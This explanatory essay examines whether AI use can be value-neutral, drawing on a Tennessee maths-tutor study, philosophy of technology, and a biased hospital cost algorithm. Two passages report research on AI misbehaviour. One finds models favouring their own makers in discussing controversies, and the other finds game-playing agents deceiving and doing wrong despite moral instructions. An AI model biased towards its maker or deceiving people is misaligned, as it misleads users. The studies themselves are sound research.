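# Whether AI use can be value-neutral, and how American and Chinese values shape what AI is used for

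## What does it mean to call a use of AI value-neutral?

To call an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or a use of one, value-neutral is to say that it favours no particular view of what is good or worth doing. People who hold some version of this view often compare AI to a knife, which is neither good nor bad, and give the credit or blame to whoever uses it. Critics reply that somebody has to decide what to use AI for and what counts as success, and that those decisions involve values. Some people also expect the United States and China, which build most of the leading systems, to use AI for different goals because American and Chinese ideas of a good life differ.

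An ordinary case illustrates the dispute. Between 2024 and 2026, middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, gave some pupils Khanmigo, an AI maths tutor made by the education non-profit Khan Academy. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports on the programme in 18 schools. Pupils who were behind in maths already attended a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. In grades that the researchers picked at random, pupils spent this session practising on Khan Academy's exercises, with the tutor one click away.

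People had to make several choices before any pupil logged in, though nothing here looks ideological. Somebody decided to spend money on tutoring rather than something else, even if the programme cost only about $15 per pupil a year, against several thousand dollars for intensive human tutoring. Schools also typically gave pupils who scored low in both reading and maths help with reading first. Other Americans have decided differently. *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that North Carolina's lawmakers first recommended $10 million for Khanmigo and then budgeted $500,000. The school district in North Little Rock, Arkansas, tells its teachers that extra help for a struggling pupil has to come from a human.

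A district must also decide what the tutor should improve. Hamilton County measured the maths score on MAP, a standardised test that its pupils take every trimester, and assignment to the programme raised that score by about 1.3 national percentile ranks per term. A district could instead have aimed for curiosity, obedience, or hours saved for teachers. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Schools Spend Billions on AI* that the superintendent of Sumner County, also in Tennessee, thinks the strongest tools are those that help teachers see more quickly what pupils have understood.

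Using AI also involves decisions about data. Khan Academy's software imported each pupil's latest MAP scores and chose exercises to match. Allentown, Pennsylvania, makes its suppliers promise not to train AI models on pupils' data, and Las Cruces, New Mexico, switched off the voice recording in a reading tutor called Amira. People may also not notice for a while that a system suits its users poorly. Sequeira describes a teacher who found that the AI tool she was piloting misread pupils who were still learning English.

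The tutor's teaching style was also a choice. Khanmigo withholds answers and offers hints and questions instead. Oreopoulos and Low cite an earlier experiment that supports this design. High-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams without it. A version limited to tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm. Access to the tutor was a choice too. In Hamilton County, it was limited to pupils below grade level, with a cut-off that varied from school to school.

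### Value, task choice, objective, proxy

A *value* is a standard by which some states of affairs rank above others. This definition follows the philosopher Boaz Miller's in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*. Miller prefers it to Joseph Pitt's definition of a value as an endorsement that motivates action. He objects that a person can value the beauty of mathematics without ever acting on it. He also worries that Pitt's wording comes close to ruling out in advance that objects can hold values.

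*Task choice* is the decision to apply AI to one problem rather than another. In Hamilton County, the chosen task was remedial maths rather than, say, bus timetables. An *objective* is the measurable quantity that people build or instruct an AI system to increase or predict. The programme's overall objective was the MAP score, but the language model inside the tutor had a different one, because its makers trained it to predict text. A single deployment can therefore have several objectives set by different parties.

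A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they care about. Almost everyone who cares about MAP scores does so because they want children to be able to do maths, and the score is what they can count. The GPT-4 experiment is a small example of a proxy failing to track the goal, because students solved more practice problems but learned less, as far as the exams could measure.

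### Four claims that go by one name

A claim that a use of AI is neutral is incomplete unless it specifies what the use is neutral between. People use "value-neutral" for at least four claims about AI, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

| Claim | What it would mean for the maths tutor | The question it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| The artefact has no values | The software is neither good nor bad; only the district's use of it can be | Can a tool carry values apart from the people who use it? |
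| The outputs favour no side | On a disputed subject, the tutor's replies lean towards no camp | Can AI be neutral in a narrower sense, and do American and Chinese models express different values? |
| The use serves any purpose equally | It helps the pupil who wants to understand and the pupil who only wants to finish | How do the choice of task and the choice of objective bring in values? |
| The state or company favours no view of the good life | The district takes no position on whether a studious life is better than other lives | Do the two governments point AI at different tasks, and can people who disagree about the good life share aims for AI? |

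The *neutrality thesis* is a claim about artefacts: technology itself carries no values, and only people's uses of it can be good or bad. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, asserts this in a document on how it trains its models: "The technology itself is neutral; risks arise from its practical application". The same document describes preparing special training data to align the models with human values. The two statements are compatible if the values stay with the staff who prepare the data, but hard to reconcile if values can pass into the model.

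Neutrality of outputs is a separate matter and easier to measure. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that no system can fully achieve it but that systems can approximate it, including by refusing to answer. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which draws its standards from interviews with senior experts, treats refusing to engage with a perspective the user has asked for as a failure of neutrality. The two works may concern somewhat different requests, but saying that a model "stayed neutral" means little until somebody names the standard. A more modest notion is *local neutrality*, the absence of one named kind of value, such as party politics, from how a system produces its results. For example, a maths tutor could be neutral about party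 politics and still be very strict about students showing their working.

Khanmigo is designed not to serve every purpose equally, and it is a poor tool for a pupil who wants only the answer. A weaker claim than equal service to every purpose is that a technology should serve its user and not its maker. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) call that property neutrality. They tested for it by having 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own makers' controversies more favourably than other companies'. Finke and Casper found no evidence of this bias in models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. A model with such a bias might still be even-handed about elections. The finding also does not refute DeepSeek's sentence about neutral technology, because a defender of the neutrality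 thesis can attribute the bias to the people who trained the model.

The claim about the good life comes from political philosophy, where it concerns the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* lists several versions. On one, the state should not promote the good unless the people under its authority consent. On another, a consensus in society is enough. On a third, the state should not justify what it does by appealing to ideas of the good about which people reasonably disagree. The choice of version matters even to a school board. If nearly everyone in the county thinks children should learn algebra, a board that promotes algebra as part of a good life passes the consensus test, but it fails the consent test if one family objects. Perfectionists reject all these versions because they think no general principle forbids the state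 to promote good lives.

Philosophers often call a good life in this sense *flourishing*, meaning that it goes well as a whole. Such a life may include health, relationships, meaning, character and security as well as pleasure. Perfectionists hold that some ways of living are better than others whatever a person wants, while their opponents may tie the standard to the person's own desires. The definition is compatible with both views.

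### Intention and effect

Suppose a district offers the tutor free to every pupil for optional use at home, without meaning to favour anyone. Advantaged families take up optional educational resources disproportionately, according to research that Oreopoulos and Low cite. Oreopoulos also told the education news site Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen, engaged pupil, but that most pupils do not use it that way. The offer is therefore neutral between richer and poorer families in intention but probably not in effect.

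In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), the political theorist Alan Patten distinguishes between a state's intentions in adopting a policy, the policy itself, and the effects the state can expect it to have. A policy has *neutrality of intention* if the state did not adopt it to help one conception of the good, or because it judged that conception more valuable. It has *neutrality of effect* if its expected effects on different conceptions are equal, relative to some suitable baseline. Patten thinks the test of intention is too permissive. A government might establish one church only to strengthen the state's authority, with no opinion about whether the church's teaching is true, and most people would still call the policy non-neutral. He proposes asking whether the policy itself helps or hinders rival ways of life equally.

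Neutrality of effect has had few defenders. The philosopher John Rawls thought it impossible because educational institutions inevitably tilt the social climate, and *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) applies his view to AI. That seems right for anything as widespread as schooling, which AI is on its way to becoming. Neutrality of intention is no easier to check, since, as Fisher and colleagues point out, outsiders can never fully discern what a decision-maker meant. This is even harder with AI, because the company, the district and the teacher may each have meant something different. So when a government or a company calls its AI neutral, it helps to ask which kind of neutrality it means, because AI planned with sincere impartiality can still make some ways of living much easier than others.

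### The argument from values to national goals

"American values" and "Chinese values" can refer to the values a government professes, a tradition of thought such as liberalism or Confucianism, or the values people report to researchers. These can differ within one country, so evidence about one is not automatically evidence about another. DeepSeek's sentence about neutral technology, for instance, is evidence about a company in Hangzhou, but only weak evidence about any of the three.

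With that in hand, the reasoning that leads from the maths tutor to whole countries can be set out in four steps:

1. Every use of AI needs a task and an objective.
2. Choosing a task and an objective ranks some outcomes above others.
3. Countries rank outcomes differently.
4. Therefore, countries will point AI at different goals.

Premises 1 and 2 are conceptual, so if they are true, it is because of what it means to use AI and to choose. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, builds the first into its definition of an AI system, which works "for explicit or implicit objectives". Once implicit objectives count, no survey could find a use without an objective, which makes the premise safe but not very informative. Rehak (2025) gives it more content in *AI Narrative Breakdown*. He argues that calls to use AI for "better" political or managerial decisions skip the question of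 what "better" means, which people have to answer before a system has anything to optimise.

The premise about ranking needs qualifying, because not every selection ranks. The Hamilton County researchers drew grades by lot, which does not imply that some children matter more than others. But nobody chose remedial maths or the MAP score by lot. A choice can also rank outcomes without revealing much about the chooser's deeper standards. According to Jacobson, Louisiana paid for Amira with $3.6 million of COVID relief money. A state with relief money to spend may buy things it would not otherwise have prioritised.

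Premise 3 is empirical, and it could be true of two governments but false of their populations. The American school districts disagree about whether a machine should help a struggling reader, even though they are in the same country. Anyone defending the premise therefore has to find differences between countries that are clear despite the disagreement within each one.

The conclusion follows only if a country's ranking of outcomes governs what its people and institutions do with AI more than prices, laws or military rivalry do. This is an empirical premise that people tend to leave unstated. Rehak's example of a nearly uncontroversial use is software that monitors a machine's vibrations and warns of a breakdown. Factory owners in Ohio and Guangdong could buy the same product even if they disagreed completely about what makes life worth living. In his school example, almost everyone wants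 pupils to learn more, but a system that tracks their behaviour and social connections for this purpose raises disputes over teaching and privacy. Two countries could therefore choose the same task, and even the same test score, but still differ in their values over how much a tutor may record about a child.

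## Can a tool carry values apart from the people who use it?

DeepSeek calls technology neutral without arguing for it, as most people do. The philosopher Joseph Pitt did argue for it, in 2014. Miller, who disagrees with him, sets the argument out as two premises and a conclusion:

1. If artefacts hold values in more than a trivial sense, people must be able to identify those values empirically from the artefacts.
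2. Nobody can identify values empirically from artefacts.
3. Therefore, artefacts either hold no values or hold them only trivially.

Pitt supports the second premise by challenging critics to find the value in a drawing of a road bridge. If a critic points to the arrow marking the bridge's height, Pitt asks why that number should be a value when the drawing's other numbers, such as the depth of the roadbed, are not. In the finished bridge he sees bricks, stones and pavement, and he asks about the values: "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?" He adds that one object can mean different things to different people. Virginia Tech's football stadium stands for prestige to the university's president and for a possible professional career to the players, so if the stadium holds a value, it is unclear whose it is.

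Pitt accepts that a tool reflects its designers' values in a trivial sense. Engineers who choose between a proven way of casting a concrete ceiling and a cheaper, less certain one have to weigh safety against cost, and the ceiling will reflect how they weighed them. But he thinks this is true of all human decisions and therefore reveals nothing special about technology. Miller replies that technology makes decisions last. The builders of the New York subway did not design it for disabled passengers, and making it accessible now would mean digging much of it up. Miller's reply applies only partly to AI. Some old software is very hard to replace (in 2016, computers from the 1970s still controlled the American nuclear arsenal), but a company can rewrite a chatbot's instructions in an afternoon.

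### Bridges, dikes and guns

The bridge in Pitt's challenge is a famous example. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) describes about two hundred overpasses above the parkways of Long Island, New York, many of them very low, with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. By Winner's account, Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, had them built low to keep out buses, which were twelve feet tall. White car owners could drive to Jones Beach, Moses's celebrated public park, but it was harder to reach for poor and black New Yorkers, who mostly used public transport.

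The story may not be true. Winner took it from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, and Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, traces Caro's evidence to interviews with two people: Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who worked for Moses, and Lee Koppelman, a planner who remembered stopping his car and measuring a bridge with his arm. Joerges notes that Koppelman spoke to Caro almost half a century after the event, and calls the story "counterfactual". According to the Washington Post's *Robert Moses and the Saga of the Racist Parkway Bridges*, Joerges considered Moses a "structural racist" but argued that all parkways of the time had low bridges. If so, the height of these bridges is poor evidence of a motive. But that does not by itself discredit Shapiro's interview, which was part of Caro's basis for writing that Moses had ordered Shapiro to build the bridges low.

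Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, points out that the philosophical argument does not have to depend on the history. Pitt claims that artefacts *cannot* hold values, so a merely possible bridge, built by a racist planner to keep buses out, would be enough of a counterexample. The logic seems right, but a bridge, real or imaginary, counts against Pitt only if the value is in the bridge as well as in the planner, and the story alone does not establish that.

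Winner's other cases vary in strength. In the 1880s, Cyrus McCormick's factory in Chicago spent about $500,000 on moulding machines that made worse castings at a higher cost. The factory abandoned them after three years, by which time they had broken the skilled workers' union. This case supports Pitt's view almost as well as Winner's, because another owner could have bought the same machines hoping to save money. The mechanical tomato harvester is harder for Pitt to explain. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton but cost more than $50,000, so it was economical only on large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. As far as Winner knew, nobody had accused the developers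 of plotting this, but the machine's size and price still favoured large growers.

Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, two Dutch philosophers of technology, compare a knife with a sea dike. A knife's function is to cut, which is separate from the good or bad ends that cutting serves. A sea dike's function is to protect people from flooding, which is hardly distinguishable from the safety people want from it, so anyone who explains what a dike is for has already named a value. They do not claim that this value would exist without people. Miller, who discusses their argument, adds that a gun floating in outer space is value-neutral because nobody is there for it to help or harm. The dispute is about whether, once people are around, some of the value belongs to the object or all of it belongs to what people do with it.

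Peter-Paul Verbeek, another philosopher of technology, argues that a gun gives the person holding it new possibilities for action, so the holder becomes a potential gunman and an adversary becomes a potential victim. When somebody gets shot, he attributes agency to the person and the gun together. Miller objects that people experience the same technology differently. He carried an M-16 rifle for about three years in a non-combat military role, and to him it was like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, wrote that it was like becoming a superhero, and that he knew he would eventually pull the trigger. Miller concludes only that Verbeek's argument may fail to persuade people who have never felt anything like what Canada describes, not that it is wrong.

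A defender of Verbeek could reply that a bored conscript can also shoot somebody, however the rifle feels to carry. But then the argument rests on what the gun makes possible, and nearly every tool makes both good and bad things possible. Noam Chomsky reportedly used the hammer as his example of neutral technology because it can build a house or crush a skull. The argument therefore needs a difference between the gun and the hammer beyond the fact that each can be used for good or harm.

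### When a feature embodies a value

Miller's own proposal does not depend on anybody's feelings. He suggests that an artefact embodies a value if it meets three conditions:

- It has a function that is value-laden.
- It needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively.
- Nothing else reasonably justifies those features.

City benches with high bars between the seats are one of Miller's examples of values in design. The bars stop homeless people from sleeping there, and if nobody can find another good reason for them, the bench embodies a judgement about who belongs in the street. A council could dispute this third condition by saying that the bars help old people stand up, and someone would then have to check whether bars of that height and spacing do. Miller treats Winner's story about Moses's bridges as true for the sake of argument, but those bridges would also fail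 the condition if all parkways had low bridges for ordinary reasons.

Khanmigo, the maths tutor in Hamilton County, is a fair test of how Miller's principle applies to AI. It withholds answers, which is a value-laden function because it puts learning ahead of finishing quickly. To perform this function, it needs an instruction or training that stops it from answering outright. It is hard to think of a good reason for this restriction other than to promote learning, since it makes the product less convenient for a pupil who just wants the answer. Khanmigo therefore seems to embody a value by Miller's principle.

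An instruction to a language model is not obviously a physical feature. Miller would probably count it as one, since he argues that content cannot exist without some material to hold it, such as data on a drive. Heyndels is unconvinced, because Pitt can agree that a message needs a material and still insist that the same material could carry a different message just as well. It is also not obvious where the value resides. The GPT-4 experiment with high-school students showed that the same language model can work with or without a tutor's limits. If only the limited version puts learning first, the value belongs to the finished tutor and not to the model underneath.

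Miller presents his principle as sufficient but not necessary. This matters for AI because many complaints about AI concern accidents. In 2009, a video showed an HP camera that followed a white woman's face but not a black man's. No function of the camera required this failure, so the principle does not cover it. Miller still thinks such failures can reveal the makers' tacit judgements about which users' needs mattered.

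Heyndels gets around Pitt's challenge more simply by asking what the artefact is for. Bricks and stones describe a bridge as a physical object, but no list of weights and dimensions settles what counts as a hammer or a car working badly. That depends on its function, which people can discover by ordinary research, as biologists do for organs and historians do for bridges. Joerges and Winner disagree about the evidence for what Moses wanted his bridges to do, which would make no sense if evidence had no bearing on the question. Bridges clearly have the purpose of carrying traffic even though nobody can point to that purpose in the drawing, so being unable to point to a value there doesn't show that the bridge has none.

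### What AI adds

Pitt also argues that people appeal to values when they make decisions, and that a bridge doesn't make any. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) argue that this reasoning counts against his position when the technology is an artificial agent, a system that pursues a goal in some environment without a person directing each step. Such an agent has to rank its options to choose among them.

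Swoboda and Lauwaert argue that an agent must contain a representation of a moral value to embody it, and that making choices is not enough. The representation they look for is a computational model that ranks the available actions by how morally desirable they are. If this model reliably steers what the agent does, they conclude that the agent embodies the value. A cash machine does not meet this standard. It displays the correct balance, which fits the value of honesty, but nothing inside it represents honesty.

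Their evidence comes from a 2023 study by Pan and colleagues that used 134 text-based adventure games. The player reads a scene and picks one of several actions, which affects what happens next. In one scene, a masked hunter has his rifle trained on the player until a friend distracts him. The player can then shoot the hunter, grab his rifle or kick his legs from under him. The researchers labelled scenes and actions for 13 categories of wrongdoing, including killing, stealing, manipulation and deception, and measured how often different agents did wrong.

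One agent used reinforcement learning, playing the game repeatedly and receiving numerical rewards for achievements. Eliminating the hunter was an achievement, so training encouraged the agent to shoot. The researchers then added what they called an artificial conscience, a language model trained on people's moral judgements about everyday situations. It scored every available action for immorality, and a higher score made the agent less likely to choose that action. With the conscience, the agent behaved better overall and in ten of the 13 categories, but worse on deception, betrayal and trespassing.

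The other agent was GPT-4. The researchers gave it written instructions to be kind, not to lie, steal or harm others, and not to be greedy or hungry for power. It then behaved better than GPT-4 without these instructions in every category except deception, where it was slightly worse. When the researchers also told it not to care about achievements, it behaved best. This is unsurprising, because some achievements required cruelty, such as "Kill a Wish", for which the player had to be very mean to a child.

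These results show that a moral component can change an agent's behaviour across many situations for which nobody wrote a specific rule. A cash machine has no such component. But the results only compare agents, and an agent that steals less often than another may still steal, so they don't support Swoboda and Lauwaert's conclusion that the agents' decisions are "consistently aligned with moral value". People also supplied the labels, so a better score means closer agreement with those people's judgements about what is wrong.

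Representing a value is also different from embodying it. Suppose a programmer reversed one sign in the artificial conscience, so that a higher immorality score made an action more attractive. The agent would still represent wrongdoing, but would use that representation to find the most immoral option. A sea dike represents nothing, yet it embodies safety if van de Poel and Kroes are right. Swoboda and Lauwaert avoid part of this problem by requiring the representation to guide the agent reliably, but their own evidence then counts against one of their main examples, honesty. GPT-4 was explicitly instructed not to lie and still did slightly worse on deception. The agent represented honesty without becoming more honest by the measure used, though this may be partly because the labels counted white lies and omissions as deception.

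Swoboda and Lauwaert also think that aligning AI with human values would be conceptually impossible if the neutrality thesis were true. That seems too strong, because a defender of the thesis can describe alignment as building a tool whose outputs match what people value, and still hold that the values belong to the people. But the defender cannot easily treat the agent's design as irrelevant to which outcomes become likely.

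### Effects that nobody intended

Van de Poel later extended the account of dikes to AI. He argues that a technology embodies a value if its designers built it to promote that value and, because of its design, using it properly does promote it. A pacemaker does not embody well-being if it is designed so badly that it doesn't help patients, even if its designers had good intentions. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing, because nobody designed it for that. Van de Poel therefore distinguishes between the values designers intend, the values a technology embodies, and the values people realise by using it.

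On van de Poel's account, a recommender system designed to serve customers well but that steadily steers them towards falsehoods does not embody untruth, because nobody designed it for untruth. It only fails to embody truth. But once a harm keeps recurring, he holds that the designers have an obligation to redesign the system. This is likely to come up often, since van de Poel, in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, considers AI systems more prone to unintended consequences than older technologies because they learn and evolve. A system can even lose a value that its designers built in, if it adapts in a way that no longer promotes that value.

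Other philosophers reject the requirement of intention. Swoboda and Lauwaert leave the question open but report the objection that if a design makes an effect likely, it does not matter whether anyone intended it. Heyndels similarly argues that technologies that worsen social inequality can go against fairness even when their makers meant well. Van de Poel worries that without this requirement, a technology would embody every possible misuse of it, so the bread knife would embody killing.

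That worry can be met without relying on intention. Swoboda and Lauwaert ask whether a tool's design gives good reason to expect a certain kind of effect. A bread knife's design gives good reason to expect that people will slice bread with it, and very little reason to expect that someone will commit murder with it. A face tracker that fails on dark skin gives good reason to expect that it will serve black users worse, even if its makers did not intend this. Expected effects in ordinary use therefore seem a better test than intention, although a designer's intention is still useful evidence about what to expect. By this test, the tomato harvester favoured large farms and the HP camera favoured white users.

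### What a defender of neutrality can still hold

Pitt suspects that people who attribute values to machines want to blame the machines for their own choices. His opponents largely agree with him about responsibility. Heyndels rejects the neutrality thesis but still thinks that people are the proper targets of blame, including for ignorance they could have avoided. Swoboda and Lauwaert do not claim that their agents have consciousness, beliefs or intentions. Even if an agent contained a detailed model of fairness, its developers and users could still be answerable for what it does.

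Miller replies that people can also use the neutrality thesis as an excuse. Albert Speer, Nazi Germany's minister of armaments, presented himself after the war as a man concerned only with technical matters. He later wrote that he had exploited technicians' devotion to their work, and that they had no scruples because technology seemed neutral. People can evade responsibility under either view, so their doing so is weak evidence about whether artefacts hold values.

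A defender can also say that the case against Pitt is narrower than it looks. One good example is enough to refute the claim that no technology can hold values, but it doesn't show that every technology holds an important one, and Heyndels accepts that some may hold none. A program that monitors vibrations in a factory may favour little beyond keeping the machines running.

Finally, one tool can serve opposing purposes, especially if it is a general-purpose language model. GPT-4 played the same games with and without moral instructions, and its users could have written very different instructions. Heyndels makes a similar point about dynamite, which people have used to kill, although by most accounts Alfred Nobel did not intend that. But this flexibility shrinks as people turn a general model into a particular product. A school district that wants quick answers and one that wants patient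 practice could both start from the same language model. Once a school installs a tutor that withholds answers, however, its pupils will find quick answers harder to get, whatever they want to use it for.

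## How do the choice of task and the choice of objective bring in values?

Any organisation that uses AI has to choose a task, a measure of success and a cut-off for action, as Hamilton County did with its maths tutor. If it has several measures, it also has to decide how much each one counts. Each of these decisions affects who benefits.

### What else the money could do

A new use of AI takes money, computing power and skilled people, which are limited even at rich companies. Choosing a task therefore has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative use of those resources. This cost is easy to overlook because software is cheap to copy. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes an American e-commerce group worth billions of dollars, with businesses in health, cars and other fields. Its central data science team had eight to eleven members,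 so any time they spent on car loans was unavailable for the health businesses.

Sometimes it is clear who loses from the choice of objective. Some American universities use a practice called financial-aid leveraging, in which they predict how much each applicant would pay to attend and how large a discount would win that applicant from a competitor. Passi and Barocas quote a journalist's example of a $20,000 scholarship, which at some universities could cover a year's tuition for one needy student. If the university splits it among four wealthier students who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, it takes in an extra $240,000 over four years. A university could instead use a similar technique to find the most diverse class that would still reach a certain graduation rate, and different students would get the money.

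Dotan and Milli (2020) argue in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that researchers also choose tasks to extend or improve a type of model they have become committed to. This reason has little to do with anyone's idea of a good society. In 2012, a deep learning model did very well in ImageNet, a contest in classifying images, and many researchers took this as evidence that deep learning would succeed elsewhere. Deep learning was weaker at logical and causal reasoning, where other types of model often did better, but researchers committed to it worked on that weakness instead of developing the alternatives.

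Deep learning needs more data and computing power than most of its rivals, so it looks best in tests where both are plentiful. Relying on such tests had political effects, however well it worked technically. Dotan and Milli argue that it favours the centralisation of power and works against privacy and the environment. Researchers who ran the tests may have had no opinion on any of these issues.

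A government that puts AI into factories before care homes ranks some outcomes above others, but, as with Louisiana's relief money, the choice reveals little about anyone's deeper standards. People can see what the government gave up, but they need further evidence to know why.

### How "quality" turned into a credit score

After picking a task, an organisation needs an objective that a machine can predict. Passi and Barocas watched the e-commerce group, which they call DataVector, choose one. One of them worked there as a data scientist for six months in 2017, and the fieldwork produced more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes.

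The project they describe was for CarCorp, a subsidiary that sold "leads" to car dealers. Each lead described someone who wanted to buy a car on credit but had a low credit score or a short credit history. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The staff at first disagreed about what quality meant. Some thought it depended on the applicant's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on how likely a particular dealer was to finance the applicant, which turned the task into matching applicants with dealers.

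CarCorp could not build this system because few dealers told it whom they had approved. The staff then turned to credit scores, which strongly influence dealers' decisions. American law barred the company from getting exact scores without the applicants' consent. It had approximate ranges for only about a tenth of its leads and hoped to predict the rest. The ranges came from different suppliers and overlapped, so the team had to reconcile, for example, one supplier's 476–525 with another's 451–500. Business analysts then offered a shortcut. Market research and trade wisdom suggested that applicants with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the team defined a good lead as a person with a score above 500. The team's models could barely distinguish people just above this line from people just below it, and the company halted the project.

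The two versions would have treated borrowers differently. Matching would have given most applicants a chance with some dealer, but it would also have reproduced any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. The cut-off at 500 would have excluded people below it even if dealers had financed similar people before, but it might have led dealers to consider applicants unlike their usual customers. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is obviously fairer, because that depends on whether it matters more to give each borrower a chance or to counter the dealers' bias.

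The staff never explicitly debated this. They talked about missing data, the price of better data and whether the model worked. Passi and Barocas conclude that such practical matters shaped the problem much more than anyone's ethical commitments did. This was one project, and it never reached borrowers, but Passi and Barocas saw similar patterns in several other projects at the company.

If the case is typical, it supports one part of the argument from values to national goals and weakens another. The choice of objective had ethical consequences. But one can infer little about the staff's idea of a good life from the number 500, because it mostly reflects a credit-reporting law, a gap in the data and a rule of thumb.

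### Cost in place of need

The best-known harmful proxy comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examined software that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This care is expensive, so hospitals wanted to find the patients who needed it most. The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical costs in the next, and hospitals used predicted cost as a proxy for need. The software did not use race as an input.

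The researchers had data on 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their predicted risk was above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker black patients below it, until black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

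The software predicted cost fairly well. At the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers point to barriers such as transport and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and how doctors perceive black patients. Because of this spending gap, even accurate predictions of cost understated black patients' need for care.

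To find out how much the objective mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models that differed only in what they predicted. The table shows the patients whom each model ranked at or above the 97th percentile.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
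| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model found many expensive patients and many sick ones, so checking only its overall accuracy might not have revealed a problem. But the black share of the group nearly doubled between the first model and the last.

Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting total cost was reasonable, since one purpose of the programme was to save money. But such programmes save money mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that cared only about its budget would therefore have had a reason to predict avoidable cost instead. In this experiment, doing so raised the black share from 14.1% to 21.0%. Predicting chronic illness looks more like a change of values, because a patient can be very ill without being about to need expensive emergency care.

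This matters for comparing countries because two institutions with the same values can choose different objectives if one has made a mistake by its own standards. If the people responsible change the objective after being shown the mistake, they probably shared the value all along.

The software's maker repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients in its own data and found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

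The company was more defensive in public. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies the product as Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth Group sold through its Optum division. On 25 October 2019, New York's health and financial regulators told the company to show that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That was true, but the regulators were objecting to the choice to design the model to predict cost.

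Biases of this kind have since become easier to find. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a tool called AEquity, tested on the same problem. Records from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, were enough to identify the least biased of the three objectives. People still had to choose to compare black patients with white patients rather than, for example, rural patients with urban ones.

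### When an aim leaves the weights open

A hospital that replaces cost with illness still has to decide how much weight to give each condition. A simple count of chronic conditions, for example, gives arthritis the same weight as kidney failure. Phillips-Brown (2023), in *Algorithmic neutrality*, argues that choices like this make full neutrality impossible for many algorithms, perhaps most of those that affect people's lives.

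On his definition, a system is neutral only if no value from outside its aim plays a role in how it produces results. A search engine's aim is relevance, so a neutral one would rank pages by relevance and nothing else. Suppose someone searches for "hurricane". One page explains in detail how hurricanes form and also discusses Hurricane Hortense, which few people remember, and forest fires. Another page is short and discusses Hurricane Katrina and tornadoes. The argument goes as follows:

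1. Relevance has several dimensions. They include how informative a page is, how prominent its examples are, and how similar its other topics are to the one in the query.
2. The detailed page does better on some dimensions and the short page on others.
3. Nothing in the idea of relevance fixes how much each dimension counts.
4. The search engine still has to put one page above the other.
5. Therefore, something other than relevance has to help decide the order.

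This situation is called *underdetermination*, because a stated aim does not settle how to weigh its parts. It doesn't arise for every pair of pages. If someone searches for the basketball player LeBron James, a page about him is more relevant than a philosopher's home page on every dimension, so ranking them requires no outside value. Phillips-Brown also accepts that local neutrality is possible.

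Phillips-Brown grants that a searcher's purpose sometimes settles the weights completely, but it does not always do so. Phillips-Brown illustrates the role of purpose with the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a priest asked him in prison why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that he did it because that was where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton stole at all, but Sutton explained why he stole from banks rather than from somewhere else. If they both typed the same question into a search engine, different pages would be relevant to each. But a child who looks up hurricanes out of curiosity has no particular facts in mind, so her purpose does not determine whether Katrina matters more than the physics of storms.

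Phillips-Brown argues that even picking the weights at random, which may seem neutral, requires first deciding what to draw lots among. Suppose two Democrats and four Republicans are running for president, and a newspaper can interview only one of them. If it draws among the six candidates, each has a one-in-six chance, but the interview is twice as likely to go to a Republican as to a Democrat. If it draws a party first, the parties have equal chances, but each Democrat then has a one-in-four chance and each Republican one in eight. The newspaper therefore has to choose between being neutral between candidates and being neutral between parties.

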